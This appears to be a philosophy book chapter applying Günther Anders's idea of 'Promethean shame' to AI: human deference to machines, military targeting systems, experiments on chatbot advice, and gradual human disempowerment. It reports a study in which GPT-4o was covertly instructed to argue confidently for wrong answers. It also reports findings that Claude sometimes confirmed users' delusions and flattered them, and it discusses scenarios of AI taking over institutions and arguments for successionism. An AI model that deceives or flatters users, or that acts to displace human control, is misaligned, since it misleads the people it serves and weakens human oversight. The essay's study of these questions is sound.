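His demand is more reasonable when it comes to shame. Anders can tell T. that a machine has no right to look down on him, but not that it is *good* to have been born, which is presumably what T. needed to hear. A Christian can say this, and so could Arendt, who saw birth as a beginning, but Anders never gave an answer of his own.

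### Simondon and the misunderstood machine

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon published *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* in 1958, two years after Anders's first volume. Like Anders, he thought modern people were estranged from machines, but he thought the main cause was that they did not understand them. According to Simondon, educated people can see a painting as a human work, but they treat a machine either as a useful lump of matter or as a robot that means them harm. He held that a machine contains human thought and gesture, fixed in its working parts.

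This contradicts Anders, who believed that people could no longer see any trace of human work in the finished product. Simondon thought they could learn to see it. One of his examples is the ribbed cylinder of an air-cooled engine. In early engines the ribs only carried off heat. Later designers also used the ribs to stiffen the cylinder, so that its walls could be thinner. Someone who knows this sees the designers' good idea in the cylinder, while T. would have seen only something superior.

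Simondon also rejected the standard that T. accepted. He considered a machine that repeats one operation perfectly rather primitive. Better machines, he thought, leave part of their operation undetermined so that they can respond to outside information, and they need people to coordinate them as an orchestra needs a conductor. A conductor has no reason to be ashamed that he plays the violin worse than the violinists. As for workers who feel replaced by machines, Simondon thought that people had been doing the machine's job, carrying and guiding tools, until there were machines to do it.

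I find this more convincing about T. than anything Anders says. T. was on a guided tour and saw the machines only when they were working properly. If he had spent a week repairing one, he would have learned how often they break down. Professional Go players, who study the programs that beat them, also show little sign of shame. Simondon's remedy does less for assembly line workers, who may understand the conveyor belt very well but still want it to move more slowly.

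It does almost nothing about the Promethean gap, since Edward Teller understood the hydrogen bomb and campaigned for it anyway.

Simondon influenced the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who based his version of this idea on the Greek myth of Prometheus. Triple Ampersand's *Promethean Shame in the Age of Rationalist Cults* (2025) retells the myth. Prometheus's brother Epimetheus handed out qualities to all the animals and forgot the humans, so Prometheus stole fire to make up for this. Stiegler concluded that humans and their tools came into being together, and Triple Ampersand argues that technology looks alien only to those who have forgotten this. The young Anders, who thought that humans had no nature apart from what they made, could have agreed with nearly all of it. Stiegler's view makes the older Anders's picture of machines as a foreign upper class look exaggerated. But tools that came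 into being with humans can still be dangerous, as weapons are.

### A drug for the planner

Suppose a company develops a drug that enlarges people's feelings until they match what people can do. The military planner takes it, and the next time a colleague raises the estimate of the dead, the planner is too upset to eat his lunch. Would Anders have grounds to object to the drug?

Whether the drug closes the gap depends first on how it works. If it simply makes the planner sad, it does not close the gap, just as an onion does not help somebody to mourn at a funeral. His grief would have to follow the facts, so that it eased if the colleague found another mistake and lowered the figure again. It would also have to remain bearable, because a man who felt a separate grief for each of the dead could not prevent a war or do anything else.

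Suppose the drug passes both tests. On the essentialist reading, Anders could still say that the planner has no right to remake himself. But Anders told his readers to widen their imagination by force, and he welcomed the new feelings that music gives its listeners, though a violin is also a device. He would have to explain why practice and violins may enlarge a person's feelings but a pill may not. He couldn't answer that the pill is unnatural, because he thought artificiality was human nature.

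On the relational reading, Anders has no objection to the drug itself, because it does what he asked for. But he has grounds to ask what it is for, as he did with human engineering. A planner might take the drug to find out whether he can go on with his work, and then refuse to. His superiors might instead hand it out so they could say that everyone involved had felt the full weight of the decision and that the bombing could therefore go ahead.

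An army would probably be more interested in a drug that widened the gap. Since the early 2000s researchers have tested whether propranolol, a common blood-pressure medicine, can weaken the emotional force of traumatic memories, with mixed results. Such a drug could help someone who has survived an ambush. In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, worried that people might also use such drugs to dull the memory of wrongs they had committed. Anders could object to that use on either reading, since Eatherly's remorse would have been an obvious candidate for such treatment.

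Anders's best objection to the enlarging drug is that people would need ever stronger doses. If production has no limit, each more powerful weapon will require a stronger dose, and people will have to keep adjusting their feelings to match. The planner would then be in the cadet's position, training to meet the demands of a device. This objection would not apply to a planner who took the drug once and then resigned. Anders could also point out that people can narrow the gap by making less.

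## Deference to more capable machines

People defer when they replace their own judgement with that of someone they think is better placed to judge. Patients defer to surgeons, for example, and most are right to do so. Anders worried that people who feel inferior to machines would come to defer to them too, even in decisions about war and peace.

### MacArthur and the electric brain

In the shame essay, Anders uses the example of General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War. As Political Theology retells the story, MacArthur had been a celebrated leader in the Second World War, but in Korea his superiors took the strategic decisions away from him and gave them to an electric brain, or computer, which would calculate from whatever data people could feed into it.

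The historical record is different. After China entered the war in late 1950, MacArthur wanted to bomb Chinese territory, and President Truman refused because he feared a wider war. On 24 March 1951 MacArthur sent China an ultimatum implying that the Americans and their allies might attack the Chinese homeland. According to the Seventh Air Force, the American air command in South Korea, he did not consult his superiors first. On 5 April a congressman read out a letter in which MacArthur criticised the government's policy. Truman's secretary of defence and senior generals agreed that MacArthur had to go, and Truman dismissed him on 11 April.

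These events can be explained without a computer. The air force was already using early computers to plan its supplies, so somebody may have run calculations about Korea, but that would not mean a machine decided whether to bomb China. Truman is also a poor example of a man escaping responsibility. He kept a sign on his desk that read "The buck stops here", and he faced a public backlash for his decision when huge crowds welcomed MacArthur home. MacArthur later became chairman of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer.

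### Profit, loss and clean hands

Anders drew two conclusions that do not depend on the story being true. The first is that a computer can take into account only what people can turn into data. He wrote that computing machines have an "idée fixe", since their abilities limit the factors they can process. Anyone who consults one about a war therefore has to enter the dead and the devastated countries as profit and loss.

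In 1956 this was almost literally true, because operators had to put everything into numbers first. A language model today can process a letter from a soldier's widow, but somebody still has to decide how much her loss should count against the capture of a harbour, and the letter may make no difference to the advice. People also left things out of their calculations before they had computers. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which a clerk could do by hand. Anders's first conclusion is about calculation in general, and computers make the problem worse mainly by hiding the calculation from the people who use the result.

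Anders also concluded that consulting a machine lets people shed responsibility. He called computers "electronic conscience automatons" and described a person who stands aside and washes his hands, "both relieved and triumphant".

Responsibility is harder to get rid of than this suggests. A president who bombed China because of a coin toss would still be responsible, but he might feel less responsible, and other people might excuse him. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because faulty accounting software showed money missing from their tills. Managers, lawyers and judges could each say they had relied on the computer. The public eventually blamed people, but by then many of the victims had lost their homes or gone to prison.

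### Schwarz on machines that propose targets

The political theorist Elke Schwarz applies both conclusions to military AI in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*. She wrote it around 2020, shortly after the United States tested a Reaper drone equipped to find and track a target by itself and then propose it to a human operator. The Department of Defense said that a human would still make the decision to kill, but Schwarz doubts that this means much.

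Schwarz argues that the operator sees the battlefield only through a screen, which leaves out whatever the system could not turn into data. He also has little time to decide. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine might finish acting before people knew enough to step in. Schwarz cites research by Missy Cummings, who found that people tend not to look for evidence against a computer's answer, and that lack of time can make this worse. An operator who approves one proposal after another also gets little practice in moral judgement. Schwarz thinks he becomes what Anders called co-machinistic, meaning that he works and judges as part of a machine. He adopts its standards of speed and efficiency and loses the skill of weighing a decision to kill.

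This plausibly explains how someone could have the final say and hardly use it. In 2003 the system at an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They acted on what the display showed and shot the aircraft down, killing both men on board.

Schwarz also borrows Madeleine Elish's description of the human operator as a "moral crumple zone". An operator can take the blame for a system he barely controlled, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. This partly contradicts Anders, who expected the person beside the machine to escape blame. If Elish is right, the people who bought and designed the machine are more likely to escape it.

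Other engineers have tried to build ethics into weapons. Ron Arkin and Patrick Ulam proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks a planned attack against the laws of war and the rules for that mission. If the attack would violate them, for example by damaging cultural property, the program blocks the weapon from firing. Two operators together can override the block with a key. Schwarz objects that such a program would not detect that it had misclassified a surrendering soldier as a fighter, or that somebody had set the permitted number of civilian deaths too high.

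She is right about both, but the program should be compared with what soldiers do without it. The men who murdered villagers at My Lai had rules too, and a rifle that would not fire would have saved lives there. Schwarz's objection applies when the governor replaces a commander's judgement, but much less when it only blocks attacks the commander would not have thought to stop.

Some of her other evidence is out of date. She mentions an experiment in which researchers got an image-recognition program to classify a turtle as a rifle, and she calls AI for targeting underdeveloped. Her argument about moral skill does not depend on that evidence, because an operator who approves excellent proposals gets no more practice than one who approves bad ones. In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), she had already recommended Anders's remedy of exercising the moral imagination so that people's capacity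 for responsibility does not waste away.

Schwarz says that our dependence on digital machines comes from a sense of "both inferiority and convenience". She does not try to measure either, and people can use a machine for convenience without feeling inferior to it, as they do with a dishwasher.

### Two reasons for giving way

Suppose two pharmacists use a program that warns them about dangerous combinations of drugs. The first follows the warnings because nearly all of them have been correct over ten years. If the program started to miss combinations she knew about, she would trust it less. She trusts it only about drugs, and would not ask it whether to forgive her sister.

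Her colleague follows the warnings because he thinks a person like him shouldn't argue with a computer. He has never looked at the program's record. If the pharmacy replaced the program with a much worse one, he would follow that too, and he might well ask it about his sister. His deference comes close to Promethean shame, although he may be modest rather than ashamed.

On an ordinary day both pharmacists click the same button. To tell them apart, one would have to see what they do when the program makes mistakes, or when it gives advice on something it has no record in. (A third pharmacist may click the button because he wants to go home.)

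A low opinion of oneself can also be correct. If the second pharmacist really forgets which drugs are dangerous together, he has a good reason to want help, but he is wrong to assume that any computer can provide it.

### When overriding makes things worse

The case for the first pharmacist's kind of deference is partly arithmetic. Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A human reviewer then overrides 100 of its answers, correcting 30 wrong ones and spoiling 70 right ones. The final score is 950 + 30 − 70, or 910, which is 40 lower than the machine's score without her.

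In general, if the machine gets M answers right and the reviewer overrides k of them, of which c were errors, the final score is:

M + c − (k − c) = M + 2c − k

This is higher than M only if c is more than half of k, so overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

The reviewer in the example is competent. She caught 30 of the machine's 50 errors. If she had picked 100 answers to override at random, she would have caught about five and brought the score down to 860. But even if she had caught all 50, her 100 overrides would have left the score where it started, because she would also have overruled 50 correct answers. A reviewer should therefore overrule a machine less often as it improves.

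Her doubts are still useful if she instead passes the 100 doubtful cases to a specialist who has time to get them all right. The 30 errors disappear, the 70 correct answers stay correct, and the score rises to 980.

A record of 950 in 1,000 is also an average, and a machine may do much worse in unusual cases. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Petrov had information that the system did not use. That is the best reason for overriding a machine, and it doesn't require a higher opinion of human judgement in general.

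The rule about half the overrides also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the machine reads scans, and all 100 overrides change "healthy" to "tumour". Thirty people with a tumour now get treatment, and 70 healthy people have to come back for another scan. The score has still fallen to 910, but most patients would prefer this reviewer to the machine alone. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, overriding "healthy" makes sense whenever the chance that the machine is wrong is above one in eleven.

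Whether it is ten times as bad or fifty times is not something the scans can tell anybody.

### Questions without an answer key

In 1951 somebody might have asked a computer whether the Soviet Union would enter the war if the United States bombed China. This is a very hard question of fact, and if the machine had forecast many earlier wars well, its answer would have been worth considering. But a machine can't have a record of 950 correct answers to questions like whether the United States *should* have run that risk to win in Korea, because nobody has an answer key to mark them with. The argument from reliability therefore gives people no reason to defer on such questions, and Anders's objection is strongest here.

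Value judgements also affect answers that look purely factual. Suppose a targeting system marks a vehicle in red whenever it calculates at least a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is a rocket launcher. Somebody has decided that it is acceptable to be wrong about up to one marked vehicle in ten, and perhaps to kill the family inside. The operator, who sees only the red mark, thinks he is deferring to the machine about what the vehicle is, but he is also deferring to whoever chose the 90 per cent threshold.

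One possible solution is to ask the public what it values and program the machine accordingly. Researchers at MIT created an online game called the Moral Machine, in which players decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Players in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions. Schwarz accepts that the researchers didn't want governments to simply adopt the results, but she worries that people will mistake a survey for moral reasoning. The results give her some support, since players tended to spare people of higher social status, which few of them would defend as a rule for real cars.

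Still, people sometimes have good reason to defer to others about values. A woman who knows that she cannot be fair to her former husband may ask a friend whether to let him have the children at Christmas. She has seen the friend's judgement over many years and can ask for the friend's reasons. A machine might earn some of the same trust, and Anders would need a further argument to show that it never could.

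Such an argument exists for decisions about war. Truman had the right to decide because Americans had elected him and could vote his party out of office, as they did in 1952. He did not need to be the wisest person available. Neither MacArthur nor a machine with better judgement than Truman's would have had that right.

### Experiments on following advice

Psychologists were studying how people react to advice from computers well before chatbots existed, and their best-known results seem to contradict each other. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people prefer such advice to advice from people. In one experiment, about 200 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. On average, they moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent when they believed the same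 number came from other people. In a later experiment, national security professionals gave the algorithm less weight, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people reject algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Participants predicted how well business students would do, and could earn money by betting on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. About two thirds of those who had not seen the model at work bet on it, compared with about a quarter of those who had, although the model made smaller mistakes than they did.

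The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants did not see the algorithm fail. Dietvorst's participants are more interesting for Anders, because some of them bet on themselves even though they had just seen the model outperform them. T., who hid his hands at the exhibition of machines, would surely have bet on the model.

Both teams used simple algorithms that produced a number, whereas a chatbot also gives reasons in fluent sentences. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with such answers. They call adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from handing over a well-defined task, as people do with a calculator.

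In three experiments, Shaw and Nave had 1,372 people solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the others.

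The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. People without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Those with a chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles and followed about four in five of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than those without one, although about half of its answers were wrong.

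In the third experiment, the researchers paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. But they still did worse with a faulty chatbot (45.5 per cent correct) than without one (64.2 per cent).

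The second experiment bears on Schwarz's worry about haste. Half of the participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but they consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answers no more often than the others did. Solving a puzzle in an online survey is very different from responding to a missile attack, and typing a question to a chatbot takes time. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people in a hurry always rely more on the machine.

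The participants' deference was understandable. Most people would expect a chatbot to solve such puzzles, but the researchers had rigged this one, and in the first two experiments nobody told the participants when it failed. Shaw and Nave point out that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person. The override calculation supports this. In the first experiment, people rejected 20.2 per cent of the wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of the right ones. With a chatbot that is wrong half the time, about three quarters of those rejections are justified. But if people rejected answers at the same rates from a machine that is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, they would correct about 10 errors and replace about 69 correct answers with wrong ones, leaving 891 correct. People would do better to doubt the first machine more and the second less, but they often don't know which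 one they are using.

Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, summarises their view as the claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their three experiments all used the same seven puzzles, so they cannot establish such a general claim.

Even sensible deference may weaken people's skills, a harm that the calculation leaves out. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before the AI arrived. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed too. But if the AI caused the decline, it harmed skills that the doctors would need if the system failed, and they could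 have lost those skills without feeling inferior to the machine.

### Asking a chatbot how to live

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people ask a chatbot in ordinary life, where, unlike in the puzzles, there is often no correct answer. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models rate and summarise the conversations.

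Sharma and colleagues call someone disempowered in a situation if his beliefs about it are false, or if his judgements or actions do not match his own values. A man who wants to save a forest might ask an AI to write his letter to the council, then send it without noticing that it supports the developers. They do not consider deference harmful in itself. Nor do they consider every loss of skill harmful, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because he has GPS is no worse off.

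Because the researchers could rarely tell a person's real values from a transcript, they mostly measured the *potential* for such harm. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (below 1 per cent).

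One would hope that people would defer less to an AI when they can't check its answers. A programmer can find out how far to trust the AI by running the code, but people who asked whether a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic" often got a confident verdict, based on one side of the story, that they had no way of checking. Some asked for complete messages to send to the people they loved and apparently sent them unchanged. A few came back to say that they regretted it. The researchers report the phrase "It wasn't me," and say that another user wished he had listened to his own intuition.

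In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. They suggest the approval may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". It could also mean that people like to hear that they are right, since the AI most often distorted someone's picture of reality by agreeing with him. A person who looks for agreement has not given up his own judgement.

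### Looking for shame

Some users do sound as if they feel inferior. Sharma and colleagues rated how much people treated the AI as an authority, and their examples include "you know better than me" and "I submit". In extreme cases, users called the AI "Master" and described themselves as useless.

It is hard to say that these users share T.'s attitude to machines, for two reasons. First, some of the conversations were role play, and the rating system even picked up users who made the AI call *them* "Master". Second, the users gave the AI the titles of people and gods, such as "Sensei", "Daddy" and "Lord". T. looked up to machines because they were unlike people, but these users seem to want a teacher, a parent or a lover. Many users who depended heavily on the AI were in serious distress, and people in distress have long looked for someone to tell them what to do.

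None of these researchers measured shame. Shaw and Nave measured how much people trusted AI, how much they enjoyed thinking and how well they did on a short intelligence test. People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. This suggests that they overestimated the chatbot, but we can't tell from it what they thought of themselves. Shaw and Nave say that people's confidence in their own reasoning probably matters, but they did not test it.

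A survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer. They asked 319 people who used AI at work about specific tasks they had done with it. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically. This fits the idea that feeling inferior encourages deference. But the answers were self-reports, and they cannot show whether the confidence or the difference in critical thinking came first. A person can also doubt his skill at a task without being ashamed of having been born rather than made.

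Anders's own account also has a problem, because shame could discourage deference. Ashamed people hide, and T. lowered his eyes when the machines began to run. A man like him might avoid asking a machine for advice, because every good answer would remind him of his defects. Unlike T., the people Anders describes handing their decisions to computers are relieved and triumphant. Their deference would follow more directly from what Anders called desertion, accepting the machine's standards as one's own, which a person can do cheerfully.

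An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could have a program beat half the participants at an unrelated task, such as remembering long numbers, and then give all the participants its advice on a subject where they can see its record is poor. If those who lost to the program followed the bad advice more often than the others, a feeling of inferiority would be a likely cause. If they followed it less often, they might be hiding from the program as T. did, or they might be annoyed with it.

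## Gradual disempowerment and the loss of human participation

A person who never asks a chatbot for advice can still lose influence because of AI. If her employer no longer needs her work and her government no longer needs her taxes, both have less reason to care what she wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future in this way. No AI would have to seize power or even want it. People would gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as cheaper and better machines took over their part in each.

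### Institutions that need people

Institutions serve people partly because voters can dismiss a government and shoppers can avoid a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also serve people because they can't run without people. A company needs workers, and customers who have earned wages somewhere. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. On 22 December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu against demonstrators, and he fled the same day. Unlike autonomous drones, his soldiers had friends and relatives in the crowds.

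Culture depends on people too. An idea that ruins everybody who holds it usually dies out with them. The Shakers, an American sect that gave up sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have almost none. If AI systems write most of the books, songs and posts, an idea can spread even if it harms people, because those systems don't have to eat or raise children.

Oil states offer some evidence for this argument. A government that sells oil needs little tax revenue from its citizens, and political scientists have long argued that it can ignore them more easily. But Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Institutions may therefore keep serving people long after they stop depending on them, though Norway still depends on its citizens for nearly everything except oil revenue.

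The economy, culture and the state normally correct each other. When British factories worked children for twelve hours a day, campaigners and newspapers complained, and Parliament limited the hours. Kulveit and colleagues think these corrections could fail together. If most people in a country lost their wages to AI, they would have less money for newspapers, unions and parties, so companies would find it easier to get the laws they want. The companies would then replace more people, and the AI systems writing most of what people read would describe these replacements as progress.

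Competition drives the process even if nobody likes where it is going. A firm that keeps its human accountants while its rivals switch to cheaper software loses business. A general who insists on approving every shot may lose to one who doesn't. The firm's owner and the general can both see what will happen if everyone hands such work to machines, and still have good reason to do it themselves.

### "Without us"

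Anders had noticed this tendency decades earlier. In the 1956 volume he wrote that people constantly try to make things that work smoothly without them, and so make themselves superfluous. They never completely succeed, but he thought only the tendency mattered, and he gave it the slogan "without us".

This slogan applies to a washing machine as well as to an automated factory, and hardly anybody wants to give up the time saved and go back to the washboard. It becomes alarming when a government can work without us, because citizens whom the state no longer needs have lost a way of putting pressure on it. Anders did not clearly separate these cases, but the argument about gradual disempowerment distinguishes them by whether people's work had given them any power.

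Anders later claimed that technology has become the subject of history. He had already made a similar claim in the first volume, where Dawsey finds the line "technology has become our fate today". Anders meant this line to correct Marx, who had declared the economy to be our fate.

Kulveit and colleagues do not need to treat technology as the subject of history. In their account people make the decisions, at least at first, but competition leads to a combined result that few of them wanted. This explains a process that Anders only names. It also partly answers Traverso's objection that nobody can be guilty if technology makes history. A manager who dismisses his accountants is responsible for dismissing them, even though keeping them would not have stopped the whole process.

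Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that even this account gives people too small a role. He objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and fear of AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI in question exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

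History supports him up to a point, since unions, factory laws and welfare states were all partly reactions to machines. But the unions succeeded because employers needed their members' work, and people whom nobody employs can't stop anything by striking. They could still vote or riot, so the process would probably be much less smooth than the scenarios suggest, but we don't know who would win.

### Who would own the machines

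In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how advanced AI could change society, accepts that people may lose their wages but doubts that they would all lose their wealth. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax away more than half of their earnings and give the money to people. As long as people have the money, they decide as customers which kinds of culture are profitable.

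Davidson therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers warned them it was about to happen. His argument depends largely on alignment, the technical problem of getting AI to do what people intend. He guesses that a future in which engineers solve this problem but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

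Somebody who owns no shares may see little difference between rule by a few dozen trillionaires and rule by machines, because the trillionaires would need her as little as the machines would. But human rulers know what hunger and boredom are like, and some of them may care about her.

Kulveit replied that owners depend on a state to protect their property. A worker whose savings disappear can earn more, but a pensioner whose pension disappears may starve, and in this future everybody would be in the pensioner's position. People could also own things in name only, much as His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes on behalf of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them.

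The example is good but leaves out a lot of violence. Parliament fought and executed Charles I, and James II fled abroad when an invading army supported his opponents. Shareholders would certainly notice if they lost their power that way. Later kings lost some of their remaining power peacefully, once they knew what could happen to kings who resisted.

Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people control states and large companies even now. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than he runs it, and that a government's AI would serve the institution too. Davidson asks why the government's leaders would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that they might foresee it and accept it. A ruler could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and give his AI full control of his domain afterwards. Others would then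 face pressure to make the same bargain, because someone who refused might not stay powerful long enough to act on his concern about the future.

How much such short-sightedness would cost depends on whether the loss repeats. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined that AI owned 1 per cent of the world's resources and spent all of it on influencing the distant future, while people owned 99 per cent and spent only a tenth of theirs on it. The AI's share of this spending would be

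1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 per cent. That is nine times its share of the wealth, but people would still have most of the influence. The outlook is worse if AI also gets richer faster because it saves everything. If its wealth grew 5 per cent a year relative to people's, it would catch up with theirs in about 94 years. A tax could prevent this, provided that people still controlled the tax office.

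Davidson also thinks that people will be able to deal with gradual disempowerment when they see it, since it is slow by definition, and that they could even ask AI to help. He may be right, but there is no obvious day on which to object to a slow loss, because each step, such as a company replacing its accountants, is ordinary.

### Capital or machinery

Dawsey, who objects that Anders's account of shame leaves out profit and the owners of the machines, also suspects Anders of fetishising technology, that is, of attributing to machines a power that belongs to relations between people. He also asks what social force could resist the rule of machines. If the problem lies in how humans are made, there is no obvious group to organise.

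Toscano takes this further in *The World is Already Without Us*. Marx called machines dead labour because they contain people's past work, which the machines' owners can use to command present work. Toscano thinks this explains both the enormous power that Anders attributes to "us" and our inability to use it. He objects that Anders treats humanity, even in its humiliation, as potentially a single agent. He discusses a similar dispute about climate change, in which the ecologists Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg argue that it makes no sense to blame humanity as a whole when people use such different amounts of energy. People also differ in their control over technology. A woman who ploughs with an ox has no part in the data centre owner's decision about what the data centre is for.

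Fuchs is more sympathetic to Anders. He quotes Marx's description of a factory where the "automaton itself is the subject" and the workers are merely its conscious organs. This sounds like Anders, but in Marx's factory somebody has installed the automaton to make money.

Competition supports the Marxists on one important point, that technology does not set the course of history on its own. If whatever can be made must be made, as in Anders's commandment, Concorde should still be flying. It could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but the airlines withdrew it in 2003 because it was no longer profitable, and passengers went back to journeys of seven hours or more.

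Profit does not explain everything either. The Soviet Union had no capitalists, and it tested an atomic bomb in 1949 because the United States already had one. Generals would go on competing even if workers owned every company. Public ownership of AI could reduce the concentration of wealth that Davidson expects by spreading the income more evenly, but governments would still fear that another country's AI might get ahead.

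The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe is closer to Marx than to Anders, but it is broader than capitalism. Marx called the capitalist "capital personified", a man who has to keep accumulating or go out of business. In the worst outcome, AI systems would run companies that traded with one another and reinvested everything, and accumulation could continue after AI had replaced the capitalist too.

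### Proud people lose their jobs too

This mechanism does not require anyone to feel Promethean shame. An accountant who is proud of her work costs as much to employ as one who is ashamed of it, and her employer will replace her for the same reason.

The Luddites were an early example of this. Between 1811 and 1816, these English textile workers smashed machines that threatened their trades. They did not look up to the machines, and some complained that the new methods produced worse stockings. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Machines still took over most of their work in the following decades.

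Shame could still make people give in sooner. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. People who saw themselves as slow, faulty writing machines would have found it harder to hold out that long. But the studios also gave way because they could not yet make their programmes without writers. If they had been able to, the writers' self-respect would have helped them much less in the negotiations.

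Shame might have more effect on politics. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may come to regard human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk". The air force instructor made a very similar judgment about pilots when he called the human being a faulty construction, but here it applies to voters and ministers. Citizens who thought of themselves this way would be unlikely to demand a say in political decisions.

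Davidson thinks that this view of human decisions could be reasonable. If a well-meaning AI were much wiser than people, letting people decide would be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He is no more ashamed of this than a patient is of letting a surgeon operate. One can object to his view even if people decide badly. A child's parents usually love him, the law restrains them, and in a few years he will be an adult. People who handed their government over to an AI would have no such assurance, and if its decisions went against their interests, they might have nothing left to bargain with.

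### Welcoming a successor

Successionists would be glad to see AI take humanity's place. Their view seems at first to be the purest form of Promethean shame, since they have concluded that machines deserve the future more than people do.

Fuchs makes a similar claim about Ray Kurzweil and others who want to merge people with computers. He thinks Promethean shame is most evident in them, and adds that in a capitalist society the rich would probably make themselves immortal and leave everybody else behind. His interpretation fits Kurzweil fairly well, since he wants the durability and backup copies that T. could only envy. But a person who wants to become a machine hopes to survive the change, while a successionist accepts that he may not survive.

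Successionists can also be proud. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's descendants. A mother whose daughter beats her at chess usually feels no shame, because she sees the victory as partly her own. Anders thought this pride of the maker had given way to shame. Moravec had a better claim to it than most people because he built robots.

Kulveit proposed another explanation in a 2025 essay on how AI successionism spreads. People find it painful to believe that AI may replace or kill them, and it must be especially so for those building it. Ideas that relieve this discomfort by presenting the replacement as good, heroic or inevitable therefore spread more easily, whether or not they are true. On this account, an engineer may become a successionist because he can't bear to think he is helping to cause a disaster.

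*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how successionism could combine with competition. Davidson imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. People who hand more over to slightly misaligned AI get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They ask who they are to judge an AI that wants to spend resources on making paperclips. They also prefer AI systems that play down the danger. More careful people start fewer companies and own less and less. In this story, successionism makes people stop resisting, as Anders might have expected shame to do, but they feel good about it.

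Kulveit's explanation doesn't show that successionism is false. A comforting belief can be true, and the belief that humans should always remain in charge is comforting too, so both have to be judged by the arguments for them. Commenting on Kulveit's post about the paper, Matthew Barnett compared humans to the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution. Few people now think this was bad, so perhaps a peaceful decline of human power could also be good.

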